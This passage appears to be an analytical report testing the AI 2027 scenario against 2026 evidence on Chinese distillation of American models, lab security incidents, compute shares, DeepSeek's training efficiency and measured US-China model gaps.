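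Several analysts think distillation has contributed to Chinese AI progress, but only modestly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, says that data from frontier models is an efficient way to give a new model its first reasoning skills but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. It predicts that Chinese labs would not suffer greatly if they lost access to this data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback. It says independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

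The labs can also distil from open-weight models. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best of these are now good enough, and they may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. A company that lost access to Claude and GPT could therefore continue to distil.

Distillation is also only one way to keep up with leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that labs with little compute can keep pace by copying others' innovations, and does not expect them to discover new methods faster than richer labs. A Chinese lab can copy innovations from published papers, released models or people hired from other labs, without querying Claude.

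Benchmark scores cannot settle the argument. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine advances, and notes that convergence between the two countries' models does not establish its cause. On the index SCSP uses, the American lead grew between January and November 2025, while distillation was under way, though it might have grown more without distillation. A direct test would train the same Chinese model with and without the American data, but only the companies are well placed to run it.

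Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. Anthropic has long supported export controls and competes with these labs, so it has an interest in this explanation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the controls do not cover the extraction itself. A government that relies on them to preserve a lead therefore leaves this route open.

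### The intrusion into OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the researchers' own account, says the work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery. They proved their access by proposing a harmless code change and avoided reading anything sensitive. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their report and later paid them $6,500. Claude models helped the three researchers, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are.

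The researchers' account does not indicate that they could have reached model weights, which a lab can protect separately. Code is still valuable because it can contain a lab's algorithmic secrets. The researchers believed they could also have reached other services that employees had connected to their accounts, such as email and Slack.

The people who found the weakness had far fewer resources than the attackers a lab should be able to stop at RAND's third security level. This supports the AI 2027 team's doubt that OpenAI had reached that level by mid-2026, although it is only one incident and OpenAI closed the hole within a day of hearing about it. Someone else could have found the same weakness earlier and not reported it in order to keep the access.

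### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's case is closer to ordinary industrial espionage. Ding joined Google in 2019, and prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, allegedly including chip blueprints. In 2023 he founded a company in China to train large models, and he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

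In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

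On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

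The case supports one part of the scenarios' picture of espionage, because a single employee with ordinary access took a large amount of valuable material from Google, which Dean considered probably the most secure of the labs. He did it without the planning that Dean expects of a state operation. But the material was about infrastructure, the court did not find that he meant to help a government, and the thefts began years before the period that AI 2027 describes. One conviction is also too little evidence to estimate how many employees are leaking secrets to China. Dean put the number at 20 in the leading lab by December 2026.

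### Whether distillation replaces the theft

Distillation supports the scenarios' assumption about motive, because Chinese companies want the abilities of American models enough to break rules on a large scale, and their government is apparently willing to let them. But distillation also weakens the case for stealing weights, since a company can distil each new model soon after its release without risking an agent inside the lab. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The stolen copy in AI 2027, by contrast, is soon out of date. This strengthens Harms's objection that China would be content to follow closely behind by cheaper means.

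Chinese labs can get some of the benefits of an American model without copying it. In the story, the main reason for the theft is that DeepCent wants OpenBrain's AI to do its research. The US agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. This was less secure than running a stolen model, since Anthropic could watch the work and cut off the account, but it required no spy or extra chips.

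Rivals cannot distil a model that the lab keeps to itself, such as Agent-2 in AI 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A rival without access could distil only the weaker Claude models on public sale, and in its June letter Anthropic described distillation as a way to speed up China's progress towards Mythos Preview's abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. By September the US agencies were alleging that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If they are right, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have been at most about five months ahead of Moonshot, but would have had the complete model.

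A five-month gain is small compared with the loss of a well-placed agent. It would matter far more if AI were speeding up research as it does in the scenario. With a progress multiplier of 10, five months of work would equal about four years of ordinary algorithmic research. Labs might also hold back their best models for longer, to protect a lead or because the models are too dangerous to release. Distillation has therefore replaced weight theft for models on public sale, but it does not confirm that China will steal a secret one. The theft in the scenario depends on a lab withholding its best model for months while using it to speed up its own research, and on Chinese leaders recognising the value of those months.

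## Shares of the world's AI computing power

China's gain from a stolen or distilled model depends partly on its share of the world's compute. AI 2027 puts that share at about 12 per cent in mid-2026. By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent has 10 per cent, OpenBrain 20 per cent and all American companies together 70 per cent. Estimates of China's real share in 2025 range from about 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

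### What a share counts

Forecasters usually convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100e, and Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5.

Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the export controls, but these amount to only about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 moves data in and out of memory so fast that it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. H100e is therefore a better guide to a chip's usefulness for training models than for running them.

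Another method is to compare electric power. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe, puts China at 11.5 per cent of the world total by power but only about 5 per cent in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

A country's share also depends on whether a forecaster counts chips by owner, location or user. Oracle and ByteDance have a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, the chips are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

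| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, in H100e, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by electric power | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones, in H100e | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

Counting by location gives the highest figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 large systems, places about 75 per cent of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

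None of these numbers measures the computing power of a single AI project. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million at the end of 2025.

### How the compute supplement reaches its figures

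In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's numbers, Dean (2025) expects the amount of new compute produced worldwide to grow about 2.2 times a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and the quantity produced growing 1.65 times. The quantity is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and by the advanced packaging that joins the two. Dean expects the raw capacity for each to double every year, but reduces the growth in chip production because newer chips are harder to make. He forecasts that the world's stock will rise from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

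Dean then divides the stock among owners, mainly according to their spending. Microsoft, for example, announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumes that 70 per cent of this goes on AI servers at about $23,000 per H100e, enough to buy 2.4 million H100e.

His figure for China has a weaker basis. For late 2024, he attributes 9 per cent of the world's compute to the four largest Chinese technology companies and another 9 per cent to owners outside the United States and China. He assumes that China uses about half of those owners' chips, because so many are in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies can rent them or smuggle them out. He uses this rough fraction, rather than an estimate of shipments, to account for much of the smuggling and renting. Adding half of 9 to 9 gives China about 14 per cent.

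By the end of 2027 the four companies own 8 per cent and the other countries 5 per cent. The same rule would give China 10.5 per cent, but Dean keeps it at around 13. Smuggling to other Chinese companies, which he expects but does not quantify, could fill the gap. The scenario's 12 per cent is a reasonable middle figure, with an error of at least a few percentage points.

### Why the US share can be 70 or 87 per cent

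Europe 2031 builds on Dean's supplement and takes from it a US share of 87 per cent for 2026, much higher than the 70 per cent in AI 2027. The two figures are compatible because one describes ownership and the other use. Dean's projections for the end of 2027 give the following totals.

| | Share of compute owned | Share of compute used |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | About 76% |
| China | 8% | About 13% |
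| Rest of the world | 5% | About 11% |

The 87 per cent American share consists of 18 points each for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, 9 each for Meta, xAI and smaller owners combined, and 6 for the leading AI company's own data centres. The figure is for 2027, but it is roughly right for 2026, since the share was already about 82 per cent in late 2024.

American companies rent some of these chips to foreign customers, which explains most of the 11-point difference between the columns. The five leading American AI developers use 65 per cent of the world's compute in Dean's projection, and all American users together use about 76 per cent. The scenario's 70 per cent falls between the two.

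### From a country's share to a project's share

A project's share of world compute equals its country's share multiplied by the fraction of the country's compute that the project controls. AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins* in reply to readers who thought it had underestimated China. The paper gives China 15 per cent of the world's compute and assumes that a national project gathers two thirds of it, or 10 per cent of the world total. America has 75 per cent, but many companies share it, so the leading one has only 15 to 20 per cent. America therefore has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. The table shows how the Chinese project's share changes with China's share of world compute and the fraction of it that the project gathers.

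| China's share of world compute | Project commands one third | Half | Two thirds | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 12% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10.8% |
| 15% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 22.5% |

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 12 per cent, so DeepCent has to command about 83 per cent of China's compute to reach 10 per cent of the world's. Even with every AI chip in the country, it would be well behind OpenBrain's 20 per cent. If DeepCent commanded two thirds of China's compute, China would need 30 per cent of the world's total for DeepCent to match OpenBrain.

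The AI Futures Project describes its assumptions as generous to China. They include poor enforcement of export controls and a China that centralises "almost all of its compute" by 2027. But the forecast gives China 15 per cent of the world's compute and its centralised project 10 per cent, which is only two thirds of the country's total. If China centralised 90 per cent, the project would have 13.5 per cent of the world's compute, nearly as much as an American leader at the bottom of the forecast's range. The result depends heavily on whether China pools its chips at all, and by late 2026 it had not. By the same formula, an American government that gave half the country's compute to OpenBrain would raise the company's share to 35 per cent.

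### How the figures compare with the record

Dean's forecast of the total was accurate. He expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running. His forecast for the leading lab was also close. He expected it to have 9 per cent of the world's compute from July 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, which is 9 per cent of the chips sold or 11 per cent of those running.

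China's share is harder to check. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count all of China's computing power, including these chips.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
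| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two estimates differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI's data cover only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's chips and legal imports add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6 per cent of the 20 million sold. The rest of the difference comes from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rentals. A second ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million, working backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need, but both calculations have wide margins of error.

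ChinaTalk's method is closer to Dean's, because both include rented and smuggled chips. Its estimate of 14 per cent supports the scenario's figure of 12 per cent, but its range of 9 to 24 per cent of the chips sold would support many other figures too.

Which chips China could bring together matters a great deal to the scenario. The next table shows how China would have compared with the leading American labs if it had pooled two thirds of its compute at the end of 2025.

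| Project | Compute, million H100e |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of all the chips Chinese companies can use | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Two thirds of the chips inside China, including smuggled ones | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 |
| Two thirds of the chips in Epoch AI's ownership count | 0.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 |

A pooled Chinese project could thus have ranked anywhere from first to just above fifth. The middle figure is the most relevant to AI 2027, because China cannot move chips it rents in Malaysia to a secured site at home. On that figure, the project would have had as much compute as Anthropic and about 70 per cent as much as OpenAI. This is a better position than DeepCent has against OpenBrain in August 2027.

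### One of China's largest sites

No Chinese data centre is close in size to the scenario's Centralized Development Zone, which contains millions of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, estimated from these how much power the computers inside could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably there. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

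In AI 2027, 40 per cent of China's compute is in the Centralized Development Zone by February 2027. Dean expected the world to have 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. If China has 12 per cent of them, the zone holds about 1.9 million, more than 20 times as many as Horinger.

The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 looks smaller in electric power than in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Horinger at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but 7 per cent of its compute. Colossus 2 ranks second by power, behind the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic.

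Comparing two sites is weak evidence about two countries, since China could have many medium-sized data centres. China's chips are dispersed. By August 2026 Horinger had used only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and on that forecast it will not come close to the zone on the scenario's schedule.

### Did the forecast underrate Chinese chips?

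Some readers objected that the production part of Dean's supplement almost ignores China. A Huawei announcement a week after AI 2027 appeared seemed to support them. Its new CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work as one large computer. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that it delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's system.

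The AI Futures Project replied that the CloudMatrix needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's system for the same performance. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips, had produced the processors, and South Korea's Samsung had produced the memory. Costs would probably rise further if Huawei had to use Chinese suppliers. The AI Futures Project also noted that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimated that export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. Assuming American companies paid the price without controls, they were buying about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies, slightly more than their existing fivefold lead.

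Later evidence mostly supports the authors. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The main constraint on Huawei is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If it could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

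Huawei's newest chip also supports the reply about foreign parts. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, than the 910C did. It performs about half as well as an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C. Huawei made the processor smaller, probably because SMIC's less advanced production lines turn out too many defective large ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign components during 2026.

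The objection is stronger for running models than for training them. Epoch AI estimates that one version of the Ascend 950 offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming the Ascend costs about $20,000. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers may get less performance from them than the specifications suggest. Chinese companies still want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

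### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

China cannot keep its share of the world's AI computing power near 12 per cent with domestic chips alone. Nvidia's output for 2026 and the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the second and third quarters come to about 26 million H100 equivalents. Twelve per cent of that is about 3.1 million, and Huawei will make less than 0.9 million. Smaller Chinese chipmakers can supply some of the difference, but most of it would have to come from foreign chips.

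The largest potential source is the H200, which the US government decided to let Nvidia sell to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that an H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20 and noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Buying that many would add roughly 6 percentage points to China's share of the world's stock. In spring 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the chip, but ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because they were still in "regulatory limbo".

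The AI Futures Project did not predict the decision to approve a much better chip. It assumed that Washington would enforce its controls badly but might tighten them as it took the race more seriously.

Estimates of chip smuggling are too uncertain to settle the national share of computing power. ChinaTalk estimated that 240,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, then raised its estimate to 312,000 after prosecutors' allegations about Supermicro executives and $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips became public. The AI Futures Project argued that the agency responsible for enforcement, with a budget of about $200 million, was far too small for its task, and thought a few hundred million dollars more could decide the AI race.

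Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument is weak because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

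According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the rule ended all Chinese rentals of chips abroad, China's share in ChinaTalk's count would fall from 14 to about 9 per cent. Companies that rely on foreign data centres would lose the most. The effect on a project like DeepCent would be smaller, because it could not have gathered those chips in China anyway.

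### What a larger share is worth

OpenBrain's 20 per cent share gives it twice DeepCent's compute, but it may not do twice as much research, because labs also use compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research. If OpenBrain did the same while DeepCent used all its compute for research, the two would have equal research compute. Dean avoids this by assuming that the leading lab cuts the share of its compute serving customers to 18 per cent by the third quarter of 2027, because its own research has become more valuable.

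Other critics thought that China's many engineers could make up for its lack of chips. The AI Futures Project replied that algorithmic secrets leak between countries, that America also recruits researchers from all over the world, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster, so it concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

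That conclusion does not follow from their numbers. If every doubling of talent has the same proportional effect, and a thousandfold increase makes research 25 times as fast, then four times the talent would make it about 1.9 times as fast. That could offset much of OpenBrain's lead in chips. It would matter less later in the story, when AI does most of the research and the number of AI researchers depends on compute.

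The value of America's lead also depends on when AI begins to transform research. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces strict controls on chipmaking equipment. It also expects China's larger electricity supply to become a greater advantage over time, and accepts that China would be in a strong position if the transformation began only in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so a delay of a year or two beyond the scenario's dates would not remove the American advantage.

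## How far Chinese models trail US ones, and what DeepSeek showed

China's best models trail America's by less time than its shortage of chips might suggest. AI 2027 puts the lag at about six months in mid-2026 and about two months in August 2027, after the theft of Agent-2.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a lag of this kind. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's best model today. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same speed. In the scenario's August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, so algorithmic research that takes OpenBrain two months takes DeepCent five. Most published estimates are backward-looking, because a forward-looking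 one requires a forecast.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, provided the first hard test of whether a chip shortage would hold China back. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It trained V3 on H800s, versions of Nvidia's H100 chip that exchange data with each other more slowly. Nvidia had designed them to satisfy the export controls of the time.

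DeepSeek's R1 was close behind the leading American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty jointly from all the scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. R1 scores 139.3, which is between OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, released four months before R1, and o1 at 142.7, released five weeks before. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which scores far lower.

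### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks called "experts", and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. This design, known as a mixture of experts, lets V3 store a great deal of knowledge while doing about 5 per cent of the arithmetic it would need if it used every parameter.

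DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs. To write the next token, a language model uses stored data about every earlier token, and in a long text these data can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" compresses the stored data. In V2, the model before V3, this helped cut the data by 93 per cent compared with an earlier DeepSeek model.

The engineers trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The smaller numbers take half the memory and roughly double a chip's top speed, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run, so they kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. They also had the chips exchange data while calculating, which partly made up for the H800's slower connections.

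R1 learned to reason mainly by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. DeepSeek did this without the second large network that many earlier methods needed to estimate how good an answer was likely to be.

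### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The number of hours is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. To finish in that many hours, the chips would have needed to run at only about a sixth of their top 8-bit speed.

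The $5.6 million price covers one successful training run. It omits salaries, data, the later training of R1 and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of buying the hardware. The run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and at $30,000 each they would have cost $61 million. A company repeating V3 from published instructions might spend about $5.6 million, but one that had to discover the methods itself would spend far more.

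The right comparison for this figure is therefore the $78 million reported for training GPT-4, not an American lab's annual budget.

### Does efficiency cancel an advantage in chips?

Some observers concluded that Chinese engineers could overcome the chip shortage, or even that the shortage had made them better. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* sums up the favourable view of Moonshot and DeepSeek as "constraints breed creativity". Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, provides some evidence for this view. It scores only five points lower than GPT-5 and was trained with about a sixteenth of the computation that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5.

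The opposing view is that a better method helps a lab with more chips at least as much as a lab with fewer. If a lab with 10 chips and a lab with 50 both adopt a method that triples the effective compute of each chip, the second lab still has five times as much. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could adopt them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls algorithmic improvements a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and adds that labs need compute to discover such improvements.

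Both views can be right, because they concern different goals for export controls. An efficient method leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged, so it doesn't necessarily reduce a lead. But it lets the side with fewer chips reach any given level of ability sooner. If the aim is to stop China from ever training a model that can, for example, break into power grids, more efficient methods eventually defeat the controls.

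Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had got there first. His argument is partly supported by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 6.2 over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, almost exactly the ratio between the computation used to train the two models. But V3 was a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat this trend.

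Later results fit the view that efficiency preserves the ratio. R1 was 3.4 points behind the best American model at its release. Chinese labs became much more efficient during 2025, but in December their best model scored 145.3, 8.7 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April.

### Lags measured in 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones in 2026 range from about one month to eight. The longest comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports results on hacking from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

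| Source and period | Models behind the frontier | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026, hacking skills | Z.AI's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
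| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, ECI | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The two figures for V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

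and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them are not public. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. On the two private tests it scored 46 and 44 per cent, against 79 and 78 for GPT-5.5. One likely reason for the wider gap on the private tests is that labs tune their models to well-known tests, or train them on data that contain the answers. But the private tests cover abstract reasoning and a demanding kind of programming, and V4 Pro may be weaker at these.

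The disagreement over Kimi K3 is similar. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, and it ranked third on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. As scaling01 points out, short programming problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 per cent of that index, and K3 is very good at them. The ECI gives more credit for hard problems, and on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, K3 still scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

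K3 was also weaker at hacking, the skill that most interests officials in AI 2027. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never was. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed one attempt in ten.

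Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) used a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. In CAISI's results, the same two models were 3 percentage points apart on one mathematics contest and 39 points apart on hacking. A small average gap on tests where both models score near the maximum can therefore hide a large gap on harder tasks.

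Even a lag measured in months can mislead if the leader has recently sped up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were eight ECI points behind on average in 2026. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, American labs would have needed about seven months to gain eight points, but the measured lag was only four months. A month of lag therefore seems to represent more progress in 2026 than a year earlier.

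### Models that labs hold back

All these estimates depend on when labs release their models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, more than three months before the public got a model of its class. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimated the gap at under two months if Mythos Preview is excluded and about six months if it is included.

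Including Mythos Preview leaves scaling01's backward-looking figures unchanged, because K3 was still far below it in July, but it changes the forward-looking figure. If the national trends continue, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its April launch and more than a year after Anthropic's staff began to use it. Using only the trends for Moonshot and Z.AI, the date would be late December 2026. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, which would shorten the true gap by an unknown amount.

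The two-month lag in AI 2027 is between DeepCent's models and the ones OpenBrain keeps to itself. Outsiders could not check such a figure from public tests. They might see Chinese models just behind or even ahead of the American models on sale, while the leading lab used a much better one for its own research. An American official who knew about the secret model and a Chinese official who did not would disagree about which country was ahead.

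### Open models and the case for secrecy

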